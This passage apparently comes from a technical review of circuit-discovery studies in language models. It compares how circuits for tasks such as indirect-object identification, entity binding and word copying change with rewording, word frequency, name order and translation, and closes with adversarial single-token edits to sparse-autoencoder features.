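The first step of this argument assumes that different edges mean different algorithms, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports circuits that differ in structure but show no reliable sign of computing different things. The second step depends on how the number of distinct circuits grows with the number of templates. The task would have no complete circuit if every new template brought a new circuit, but if 15 forms yield two groups, a few circuits might cover most of the wordings people use.

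### Why paraphrased datasets looked more alike

Méloux and colleagues had found much more overlap between circuits from paraphrased datasets, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80. The two studies could disagree for several reasons, which don't all imply the same thing about the model.

A high similarity index between circuits from paraphrased datasets is compatible with strong template dependence, because Méloux and colleagues averaged the edge scores over a whole dataset before they selected a circuit. If wordings A and B have completely different circuits, but every paraphrased dataset contains equal numbers of both, the average scores reflect the same mixture in every dataset, and the resulting circuits can be nearly identical. Comparing circuits from single prompts would reveal the difference.

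The changes in wording also differed in kind. A paraphrase of an IOI sentence can keep the order of the names and the counterfactual rule, but the agreement templates move the noun that decides the answer, which changes what the counterfactual removes. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so they have no figure for the task on which Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap.

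To separate these reasons, one would compare an averaged circuit for wording A alone with an averaged circuit for wording B alone, using the same kind of counterfactual for both. Rai, Geva and Yao did something close to this, and their overlaps fall between those of the other two studies.

### Weight-sparse models

If redundancy is the problem, a model with less room for it might use one circuit for all templates. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero on Python code, and found that the circuits for individual tasks became smaller. Wu and colleagues tested whether this happened because the circuits for different templates had merged.

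The prompts came from two tasks. In one, the model must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it must predict what follows "else" or "elif" in a program (a colon and a line break follow "else", whereas "elif" needs a condition first). The templates put these choices in different contexts, such as a function call, a loop or an error message. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits for prompts with different templates.

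| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights and sparse activations | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The dense model is most fairly compared with the one with 3.7 million nonzero weights, because their test losses were close. In that comparison, sparsity didn't increase the overlap on either task. Among the models with sparse weights alone, the overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. However, the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by about as much as the overlap between templates of the quotation-mark task. The smallest models may therefore reuse the same edges for many purposes instead of having one general method for each task, but Wu and colleagues leave this question open.

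These circuits for different templates overlap far more than the two groups in GPT-2 small did, and the overlap is far above chance for circuits of this size. Sparse training doesn't remove the dependence on templates, but in these code models the dependence was already weaker before that training.

### Tracing why a head attends

Most of the evidence so far concerns which edges are in a circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) also examines what information those edges carry. Its method, ACC++ (attention-causal communication), traces which earlier components caused a head to attend to a particular token. Attribution graphs leave out these causes.

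Before normalisation, the score with which a head at position d attends to position s is

score(d, s) = x_d · Ω · x_s = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) · σₖ · (vₖ · x_s).

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, and Ω is the head's fixed matrix. The second form uses the singular value decomposition to split Ω into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ with strengths σₖ. Each pair acts as a channel. The head attends from d to s if the stream at d has a large component along uₖ and the stream at s has a matching component along vₖ.

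The stream at d is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so ACC++ treats each pair of an earlier component and a channel as a candidate signal. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the head's attention weight, then removes the strongest candidates one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the graph. ACC++ does the same for the stream at s. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats the procedure for the heads that produced the signals.

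A token's attention weight depends on how its score compares with the scores of all other tokens. Suppose a head at the word "to" gives "Kelly" a score of 4 and "Jack" a score of 2, and all other tokens are negligible. The weight on "Kelly" is then e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 0.88. Removing a signal that adds 3 to the score of "Kelly" alone reduces the weight to 0.27. Removing a signal that adds 3 to both scores leaves the weight at 0.88, so that signal doesn't explain why the head attends more to "Kelly". An earlier version of the method used the scores before normalisation and included many such signals. Its average circuit on IOI prompts in Gemma-2 2B had 7,086 edges, compared with 215 in the later version.

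ACC++ needs only one run of the model, without a replacement model or a counterfactual prompt. Differences between its circuits therefore can't come from a change of counterfactual, an explanation that is hard to rule out for the agreement templates. But the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, and its circuits primarily explain where heads attend. Franco and colleagues found in a separate check that removing the signals often also affects performance on the IOI task.

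### Name order and surface wording

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts that the model answered correctly, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In the order ABBA, the indirect object comes first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to"). In the order BABA, the subject comes first ("When John and Mary …"). They treated each circuit as a set of edges labelled with their channels, calculated the Jaccard index for all pairs of circuits and grouped similar ones.

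In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear division by wording. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more, smaller clusters that followed the wording. A rewording that has little effect on the circuit in one model can therefore lead to a different circuit in another model of similar size. Wording seems to matter little in GPT-2 small, which helps to explain why Méloux and colleagues found an index of 0.89 for paraphrased IOI datasets in that model.

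The name mover in layer 9 shows how the two clusters in GPT-2 small differ. It is part of both circuits, but the signals it receives at the same token point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). In the BABA sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 6 in layer 8, an S-inhibition head, writes the same feature at "to". The name mover then attends from "to" to "Kelly" because both tokens carry this feature.

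This can't work for ABBA sentences, where the correct name comes first in the pair. In these sentences, the name mover relies on more general cues, such as a feature for tokens that repeat or mirror something earlier in a parallel structure. Many other signals are the same for both orders. A graph that showed only the heads wouldn't show the difference at the name mover, so a researcher could conclude that GPT-2 small handles both orders in the same way.

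This is some of the best evidence in this area that different graphs can reflect different computations, because it includes an account of what differs and why the method for one order would fail on the other. However, the account depends on descriptions of the signals that a language model wrote and a language model judged. Franco and colleagues tested whether each description fitted the signal's strongest contexts better than random contexts. In GPT-2 small, 63% passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. They regard the interpretations as suggestive. The negative cosine similarity shows that the inputs to the name mover differ, and it doesn't depend on the descriptions.

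### The same task in other languages

Translation is a more drastic rewording because it replaces nearly every token. Franco and colleagues wrote IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits used many of the same components in all four languages, as earlier research had found with other methods. Their signals were only partly shared. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, so for these prompts, reversing the two names changed the signals more than translating the whole sentence did.

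Spanish and Portuguese circuits were more mixed than the others, and more closely related languages generally had more similar circuits. In mGPT, the distance between circuits correlated with syntactic distance (0.83) and with distance on the family tree of languages (0.88). In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. These correlations are weak evidence because four languages give only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them. The reuse of components is better supported, but it again shows that circuits can share heads that exchange different information.

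### Averaged circuits for single variants

Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks, made a separate dataset for each variant, and compared the averaged circuits from these datasets. Two of the tasks were IOI and addition. The others were entity binding, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box, and sequence completion, in which it continues a repeated list of names. Some variants change the phrasing, for instance from "10 + 50 =" to "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". Others add people, boxes or numbers, or replace names with labels such as "Person X". They used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find each circuit and kept the top 5% of edges.

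The rule for making counterfactuals stayed almost the same within each task. In nearly all the IOI variants, for example, a random new name replaced the second mention of the subject. Circuit size was also constant, so it can't be why one circuit transfers better than another. Size may have been a reason in Hanna and colleagues' comparison of capitals and categories.

To test whether a circuit Cᵢ from variant i works on variant j, they compared it with the circuit that they had found on j itself:

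Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ),

where Dⱼ is a test set of 200 prompts. They counted the transfer as failed if the shortfall Δ exceeded a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. If the dedicated circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 and the floor is 0.056, a transferred circuit with 0.90 passes and one with 0.88 fails. A failed transfer can therefore be a small loss.

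The table breaks down the outcomes for the 136 pairs by task. Entity binding accounts for 101 of those pairs, so the overall totals mostly reflect that task.

| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Sequence completion transferred perfectly, as did three of the five addition pairs. None of the five failed in both directions, even though three of the five compared different phrasings of a question. Some tasks therefore seem to have circuits that still work when the prompt's surface form changes.

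The IOI circuits transferred poorly, and in GPT-2 small none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. This is hard to reconcile with the good generalisation that Nainani and colleagues found in the same model, especially as one of the variants resembles DoubleIO, with an added clause in which Mary talks on the phone. However, Nainani and colleagues tested whether a circuit found by hand still works and which components the model reuses. Rai and colleagues tested whether an automatically found circuit does as well as one made for the new sentences, and a circuit could fail this test after passing the first.

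If a circuit transfers in only one direction, the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or the two may be different mechanisms that share some parts. For example, adding three numbers plausibly includes all the steps for adding two. When Rai and colleagues let an algorithm sort the addition prompts, the circuit for three numbers worked on both kinds, while the circuit for two numbers worked only on its own kind. Because of this ambiguity, they treat only the seven cases where transfer failed in both directions as strong evidence of distinct mechanisms. Four of these involve IOI, including the change from names to letters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits for the first and the eighth box in a list also failed on each other's prompts.

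### Asking about a different position

The largest loss of faithfulness that Rai and colleagues highlight came from changing only which box the prompt asks about. Their prompts list eight objects and their boxes, from "The fan is in box E" to "the egg is in box V", and end with "Box E contains the". Asking about box V instead changes a single letter but moves the answer from the start of the list to the end. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that position and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

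The loss occurs because the edges themselves are less suited to the new prompts. It can't be explained by edges being tied to specific token positions, because these circuits merge all positions. The edges also overlap less between circuits for more distant positions. The Jaccard index was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 for the first and eighth. If sampling noise were the main cause of the low overlap, neighbouring positions would have overlapped as little as distant ones.

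Rai and colleagues cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), who found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where earlier research had described one circuit. If the balance between such mechanisms shifts with position in the list, overlap and transfer would decline gradually, as they did here.

Across all 136 pairs, by contrast, overlap is a weak guide to transfer, as explained earlier. The median indices for the three outcomes are between 0.45 and 0.55, well below the 0.80 reported by Méloux and colleagues. One would expect this difference if mixing several wordings in each dataset makes circuits look more alike. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and circuit sizes, and Rai and colleagues changed more than the wording. The overlap between circuits found on separate samples of the same variant would again be a better baseline. The noise floor can't replace it, because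 it reflects only the choice of test prompts for a fixed circuit, and a second circuit found for the same variant might perform slightly worse than the first.

### Sorting the prompts before discovery

The equal mixture of addition and box problems showed that an averaged circuit can be faithful without any sign that its dataset is mixed. On the box problems, the mixed circuit was more faithful than the dedicated one, which had a faithfulness of only 0.60. Rai and colleagues found a clearer case when they mixed IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small. The sequence completion circuit had a faithfulness of −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both. Between 88 and 99% of the edges in the mixed circuits came from at least one of the two dedicated circuits.

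A mixed circuit can work well on a task that supplies less than half of the prompts. In the same pair of tasks, the mixed circuit was already 88% as faithful on IOI as the dedicated one when IOI sentences made up 30% of the prompts. But a mixed circuit can also miss one of its tasks. With EAP instead of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, even though each task supplied half of the prompts.

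Rai and colleagues propose a remedy called data-driven circuit discovery, which adds one step to the usual procedure. Before averaging any scores, it sorts the prompts into groups that seem to rely on similar computations. It then finds a circuit for each group.

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score, and record only whether an edge is in the set.
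3. Compress these long lists of ones and zeros into 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which retains the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Group the prompts with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each one to the nearest of K centres.

In GPT-2 small, this split a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. The four IOI groups partly matched the variants, and one consisted of sentences about three people and another of sentences about two. Each circuit was highly faithful on prompts from its own task and had almost no effect on the other task. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts at random instead, every circuit worked on both tasks.

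Within a task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions, the algorithm put all the IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by a single variant, compared with an expected 50% for random groups. However, different wordings may activate different edges because their words differ, so separating the prompts is not enough to show that the model processes them by different mechanisms. The faithfulness of the resulting circuits is a better test. In four of the seven pairs, each variant had its own circuit that worked mainly on that variant, and a fifth pair showed a weaker form of this. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants in two pairs. With only seven pairs, this difference could be due to chance.

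For the other 129 pairs, sorting the prompts was not consistently better than splitting them at random. The algorithm also couldn't determine the number of groups, K. The statistical criterion for choosing K produced too many groups when all the prompts came from one task, so Rai and colleagues set K to the number of variants, which they knew because they had built the dataset. A researcher with ordinary text wouldn't know this number. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which still need testing.

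Wu and colleagues suggest going further and defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would avoid mixed circuits by definition, but it makes it harder to say what a circuit explains. Using a circuit on a new prompt requires knowing which group the prompt belongs to. Rai and colleagues leave open how to decide this and what to do with groups that nobody can describe in words. The correct grouping may also differ between models. Grouping IOI prompts by name order would work for GPT-2 small but miss the divisions by wording that Franco and colleagues found in Pythia-160M.

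## Changing only how common the words are

Rewording a prompt often also changes what the counterfactual removes, but replacing common words with rarer ones can avoid this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou, Niu, Dutta and Gurevych, keeps the task, the prompt format and the algorithm fixed and varies only how often the words occur in the model's training text. It finds different circuits for different word frequencies but no reliable sign that the circuits compute different things, a mismatch it calls "phantom specialization".

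### A copying task in four frequency bands

The task is to copy a word from a list of random words. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. For example, a shortened prompt would be "river glass maple candle … river glass maple", which continues with "candle". The prompt has no overall meaning, so its words can be common or rare without changing the task. The counterfactual prompt replaces the repeated words at the end with random words of similar frequency, so nothing in the prompt identifies the word to copy.

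Bayat Makou and colleagues used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whose training text is public. They sorted lowercase words that are single tokens into four frequency bands and matched the bands for word length, which left 703 words in each. A word in the middle of the low band occurs about 2.4 times per million tokens, and one in the middle of the very high band about 100 times. A fifth condition, the control, sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

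Even the rarest of these words occur nearly 400,000 times in the roughly 300 billion tokens of training text. The main comparison therefore covers common and less common words, but not words the model has hardly ever seen. A still rarer band had only 97 suitable words, so the researchers analysed it separately without matching for length.

For every model and condition, they drew three independent sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits. They chose each model's threshold on the control condition and used it for all bands. The four larger models solved at least 92.9% of the prompts in every band, and their circuits retained at least 80% of that accuracy. The 70M model solved only 30% of the prompts in the low band and 67% in the very high band.

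### Overlap within and between bands

The table shows the mean Jaccard indices for circuits from the same band, which are the baseline, and for circuits from different bands. The figures in brackets are the share of edges that differ, assuming the circuits are the same size.

| Model | Prompts per circuit | Same band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 256 | 0.795 (11%) | 0.763 (13%) |
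| Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.589 (26%) | 0.557 (28%) |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 0.446 (38%) | 0.430 (40%) |
| Pythia-1B | 96 | 0.478 (35%) | 0.465 (37%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64 | 0.385 (44%) | 0.366 (46%) |

Most of the difference between circuits appears even when word frequency doesn't change. The gap between the two columns is only 0.013 to 0.032, but frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, because the gap's confidence interval excludes zero in every model. Someone who compared one circuit for rarer words with one for common words in the 1.4B model would have seen an index of about 0.37 and might have attributed the whole difference to frequency. Both columns are far above chance, since two random circuits with 2.8% of the edges, the average for the 1.4B model, have an expected index of about 0.014.

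The overlap also tends to fall as the models get larger, which Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing redundancy. A simpler explanation is that the larger models had smaller samples, because the software used only one batch of prompts per circuit and their batches were smaller. If sampling noise were the only cause of the differences, then by the 1/√n rule the three largest models would have same-band indices of about 0.57, 0.64 and 0.64 with 256 prompts each. The index would then no longer decline beyond the 160M model, which has an index of 0.59. The rule is rough, and redundancy may still contribute, but the trend is poor evidence for it. Larger samples would also reduce the noise in both columns, which might make a real effect of frequency easier to see.

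### Edges that only one band needs

To find out whether the structural differences matter, the researchers sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions selected them. Edges selected in all five form the universal core, and edges selected in only one are band-specific.

Between 87 and 93% of band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three draws. Only about 1% appeared in all three, compared with 57 to 82% of universal edges. The definition of a band-specific edge favours this result, because edges that pass the threshold by chance tend to appear only once. But if a band had its own mechanism, some of its edges should have appeared in all three draws, and almost no band-specific edges did.

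On their own, band-specific edges solved almost none of the prompts. This is weaker evidence, because even an essential addition to the core would fail without it. Ranking the edges by EAP-IG is more informative. The median band-specific edge ranked at 1.1 to 3.3 times the size of the circuit, so EAP-IG would have left most of these edges out of a circuit of the same size. The median universal edge ranked well inside the cut-off. One would expect this if most band-specific edges had effects close to the threshold.

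Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured what a band's edges contribute on other bands. They started with the universal core, added the edges of one band and calculated

transfer efficiency = (average gain in accuracy on the other conditions) / (gain on the band's own condition).

A transfer efficiency near 0% would mean that the added edges help only their own band, and 100% would mean that they help all bands equally. In the 1.4B model, the core alone solved 12% of the prompts. The added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The 70M model had the lowest transfer efficiency, at 81%.

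The paper calls the added edges band-specific, but in all five models the reported gain equals the full circuit's accuracy minus the core's, apart from rounding. The calculation therefore seems to include every edge outside the universal core, even those that four of the five conditions share. That would make it less surprising that the added edges work on several bands.

A separate test avoids this problem. In the four larger models, edges shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit, so edges that appeared in only one or two conditions added almost nothing. This result gives better support than the transfer efficiency does for the claim that no band depends on edges of its own.

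The circuits have similar accuracy but often fail on different prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands and near zero for circuits from the same band. The circuits are therefore not fully interchangeable, but their disagreements don't follow word frequency.

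### From common words to rarer ones

Circuits transferred better from rarer words to common words than in the other direction, which the averages don't show. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands solved 92.1% of prompts with common words, while circuits from the two common bands solved 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. The other models showed the same pattern, with differences of 4.7 to 13.8 percentage points.

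Rarer words are somewhat harder for all the circuits, so the fairest comparison is with circuits found on the same words. In the 1.4B model, the circuits for the two rarer bands averaged about 83% on their own prompts, and the common-word circuits scored about 11 points lower on those prompts. The rarer-word circuits had no such loss on the common-word prompts, where they scored slightly higher than the common-word circuits, which averaged about 91%. The transfer efficiency doesn't show this asymmetry because it averages over both directions.

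Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size. The low-band circuits in the 1.4B model had about 2,570 edges on average, a quarter more than the very-high-band circuits, and they tend to contain a larger share of the other circuits' edges than the other circuits contain of theirs. The effect of band on size was not statistically significant in any model, but the paper's tests had little power with three circuits per band. Results from a second task support the explanation, because the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

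Another of their checks fits this explanation less well. When they lowered the threshold for a control circuit in the 1.4B model, it grew from 2,097 to 3,770 edges, more than the average for any band. Its accuracy on the four bands, relative to its accuracy on the control prompts, fell slightly, from 93.5% to 91.3%. Extra edges alone therefore did not make this circuit transfer better. The check doesn't refute the explanation, because it covered only one circuit, whose prompts already contained words from all bands. A direct test would compare rarer-word and common-word circuits with the same number of edges.

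A difference in circuit size would also need explaining, because ACDC used the same threshold for every frequency band. If more edges pass it on rarer words, more edges have a noticeable effect there. The model may use one mechanism for all words but depend on more of its connections when the words are less familiar. The specialisation would then be a matter of degree, and a circuit found on common words would still be incomplete for rarer ones.

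### Swapping internal states

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full models rather than a circuit. They ran a model on a prompt from one band and replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another band. If the model then produces the second prompt's target word, it can use the transplanted state as it would use one it computed itself. In the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. On average, success rates within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

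The researchers take this as causal evidence that the bands' representations are interchangeable. But for each model they used the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in the 70M, 160M and 410M models. The output depends entirely on what leaves the last layer at the last token, so a swap there transfers the answer no matter how the model arrived at it. In the 1B and 1.4B models, two layers remained after the swap, so the result shows that these models represent the answer in the same form across bands near the end of the computation, but not that they reach it in the same way.

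The study did find one difference, which is that predictions settled at later layers for rarer words in all five models. It measured this with the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to show which token the model would predict at that point. The delay was less than half a layer in the 70M model but about seven of 24 layers in the 1.4B model. A version of the logit lens with a separate correction for each layer also showed a delay, though a somewhat smaller one in the largest model. The cause of the delay is unknown.

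### Could the method detect two mechanisms?

These negative results would mean little if the procedure could not detect separate mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model has to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the later layers impaired only copying, and disabling the MLP blocks there impaired only recall, so the two rules depended on different components.

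The researchers then applied the same procedure to these six models. The average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, with a transfer efficiency of about −6%.

The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms that use different parts of a network, but that is the easiest case. In the IOI circuits that Franco and colleagues traced, the same name mover received different signals for different name orders. The positive control does not show whether the procedure would detect that kind of difference.

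### Subject-verb agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the model has to prefer "are" to "is". They varied how common the nouns were, using three bands of 117 noun pairs with matched word lengths.

Overlap between bands was again comparable to overlap within them, with indices of 0.54 to 0.84 between bands and 0.59 to 0.91 within bands. In three of the models, overlap was about 0.05 to 0.07 higher within bands, a larger gap than on the copying task, but in the 410M model, circuits from different bands overlapped more than circuits from the same band. Transfer efficiency was 94 to 99%. The advantage of circuits on their own band was statistically significant only in the 410M model, where it was just 1.9 percentage points.

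This supports the main result on a task that involves grammar, but it is a milder test of word frequency. The model always chooses between the same two very common verbs, while in the copying task it also has to produce the rarer word. The frequency bands were also less distinct than in the copying task, because the researchers assigned each pair to a band by the frequency of its singular form, and the plural is usually about one band rarer.

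### Testing edges or whole components

These results also depend on how strictly researchers test a circuit. Edge-level evaluation leaves only the selected edges intact and patches all others. Source-level evaluation leaves all of a component's outgoing edges intact if the circuit contains any of them. For example, if ACDC selects one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, a source-level test also keeps the other 99.

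In the 1.4B model, the universal core solved 12% of the prompts in an edge-level test and about 97% in a source-level test. A set of edges that explains little by itself can therefore look like an almost complete explanation in a source-level test. The increase was smaller in the other models, and smallest in the 70M model, at 22 percentage points.

Source-level tests have a second drawback for comparisons between inputs. They would hardly distinguish two circuits that have nearly the same components but connect them by different edges. This may partly explain why Nainani and colleagues, who compared components, saw the IOI circuit reused on altered sentences, while Rai and colleagues, who used circuits made of edges, found many failures of transfer. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate whole components.

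### Effects the study could have missed

On the copying task, circuits did slightly better on their own band in every model, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. These differences are statistically significant but close to the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, 1.3 to 2.6 points depending on the model. The true threshold is probably higher, because that estimate treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent when they come from only three draws. More draws would have taken a lot of compute, since the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

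Bayat Makou and colleagues believe the small advantage is an artefact of patching with counterfactual activations, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. With zeros, however, the circuits in the three largest models hardly worked, so there was almost nothing to compare. The test is informative only for the 160M model, where the added edges helped all bands equally. With average activations, the advantage in the three largest models was 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. A small real advantage therefore remains possible.

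Specialisation could also exist on a finer scale than edges between components. These circuits merge all token positions, so they would not show whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. The researchers checked this with EAP-IG scores and found that different bands used shared edges at slightly different positions, but they did not test whether these differences affect performance.

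Specialisation within an MLP block is a more serious possibility, because these graphs treat the whole block as a single node. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) examined individual neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models. Predicting rare tokens required neurons beyond those that suffice for common ones. The extra neurons were scattered across the layer, and the models used no special attention routes to reach them. *Emergent Specialization* reports that neurons with a strong influence on rare tokens tend to be active together. An edge-level circuit would look the same whether or not such neurons took part, so these findings are compatible with the absence of separate circuits. Graphs of learned features might show the difference, a question Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open.

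### Why rewording can still break a circuit

Changing how common the words were had little effect on whether circuits worked, but changing a prompt's wording or structure often made the circuits less faithful. Both results can be true because a network has to do different things to handle each kind of change.

In the copying task, the target always follows the same five words, and the model always has to look back to the same place. Rarer words change what information the model has to move, but not where it has to move it from or to. A new name order or a question about a different box changes where the relevant information is, so different heads may have to move it, or the same heads may have to respond to different cues.

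The model they tested also apparently learned only one way of copying, since it never produced the target word when the researchers placed that word before the five words instead of after them. They chose the copying task partly because they consider it to have a single mechanism. The study therefore shows that ACDC can return quite different graphs for what is probably one mechanism. It can't show how often different graphs come from a single mechanism on tasks where a model has several available.

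In both lines of research, the overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they function alike. In the 1.4B model, circuits from different bands had an overlap index of 0.37, but a circuit's accuracy was on average only about two points lower on other bands than on its own. Rai and colleagues' circuits for the first and eighth boxes overlapped slightly more, but the first box's circuit did badly on questions about the eighth box.

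The studies also seem to disagree partly because they define success differently. Rai and colleagues judged each direction of transfer separately. By their standard, the 1.4B model's common-word circuits would probably fail on rarer words, where they lose 11 points, while its rarer-word circuits would pass on common words. This would count as transfer in one direction only, which was the most frequent outcome for their own task variants.

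## What has been measured on graphs of learned features

Much less is known about how input changes affect feature graphs than about how they affect graphs of heads and MLP blocks. For the latter, researchers have resampled whole datasets, compared variants of the same task and varied word frequency, but there seem to be no equivalent experiments for feature graphs. Most existing results concern which features are active on a prompt. They reveal little about the edges between features, or about whether a graph from one prompt works on another.

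Li and Subramani's study of single-prompt circuits is still the most direct comparison of components and SAE features. Components recurred across a task's prompts far more often than features did. The comparison is somewhat biased against features, because components overlap more by chance and two different features can have nearly the same meaning.

### Three ways a feature graph can change

The next table gives invented values for attribution graphs of the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and three rewordings. Each graph includes only the edges into a single target feature, which promotes the answer "Austin". Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target.

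| Source | Original | Different features | Different links | Poor reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Texas feature | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 0 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Second Texas feature | 0 | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital feature | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Error terms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

In the first rewording, a different Texas feature is active, perhaps one for Texas as a place to live rather than as a political unit. The two graphs share only the capital feature and the target, so their Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.5. If the two Texas features point in similar directions, the model's computation may have hardly changed.

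In the second case, the same features are active with the same strength, so the graphs have the same nodes, but the attention heads bring less information about Texas to the end of the prompt and more about capitals. Whether the graphs look different depends on the pruning rule. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, removes every edge below a fixed value. A cut-off of 1.0 would remove the Texas edge.

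In the third, the transcoder misses most of the information about Texas, and the error terms make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that error terms are unique to each input. Error nodes at the same place in two graphs may therefore contain completely different information, and counting them as shared would exaggerate the overlap.

Changes in the links are the least studied of the three. Attribution graphs can't explain link changes caused by shifts in attention. ACC++ can explain these changes and found language-specific signals, but its signals are not features from a trained dictionary.

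### Changing the features with one token

Only active features can become nodes, so an edit that changes which features are active also changes which graphs are possible. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for single-token edits that do this as effectively as possible. If I(x) is the set of the k most active features on a text x, the distance between two texts is

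d(x, x′) = 1 − |I(x) ∩ I(x′)| / k.

An untargeted attack searches for the text x′ that maximises d(x, x′) while differing from x by at most one token. A targeted attack takes an unrelated text y and minimises d(x′, y) under the same restriction. Other attacks try to switch a single feature on or off. For each position in the text, the algorithm uses gradients to find up to 300 promising tokens, tries a sample of them and keeps the best. It repeats this for 10 to 30 rounds. Li and colleagues attacked every position in turn, also tried adding a token at the end, and averaged the results.

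The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and features were read at the last token, after an added phrase prompting for the sentence's topic. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, untargeted attacks left only 20 to 30% of the original features among the most active ones. Targeted attacks nearly doubled the feature overlap with the unrelated text from a starting level below 30%. Attacks on individually selected features succeeded for more than 60% of them, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. The attacks consistently failed to activate the features that were least active on the original text, many of which probably never activate on any input.

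An adversarial edit is the most disruptive one found in a long search, so its effect does not show how much an ordinary rewording would change the active features. Li and colleagues also had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66 to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and SAE. If the sets of features are equal in size, this corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.49 to 0.58, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 after an untargeted attack.

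Substituting a synonym replaces about a third of the active features, which is a lot for so small a change. But it never switched off any of the individual features selected for this test, which were the most active ones on the original text, so the turnover seems to affect mainly the weaker features. These are also less likely to survive pruning, so the graph might change less than the full list of active features does.

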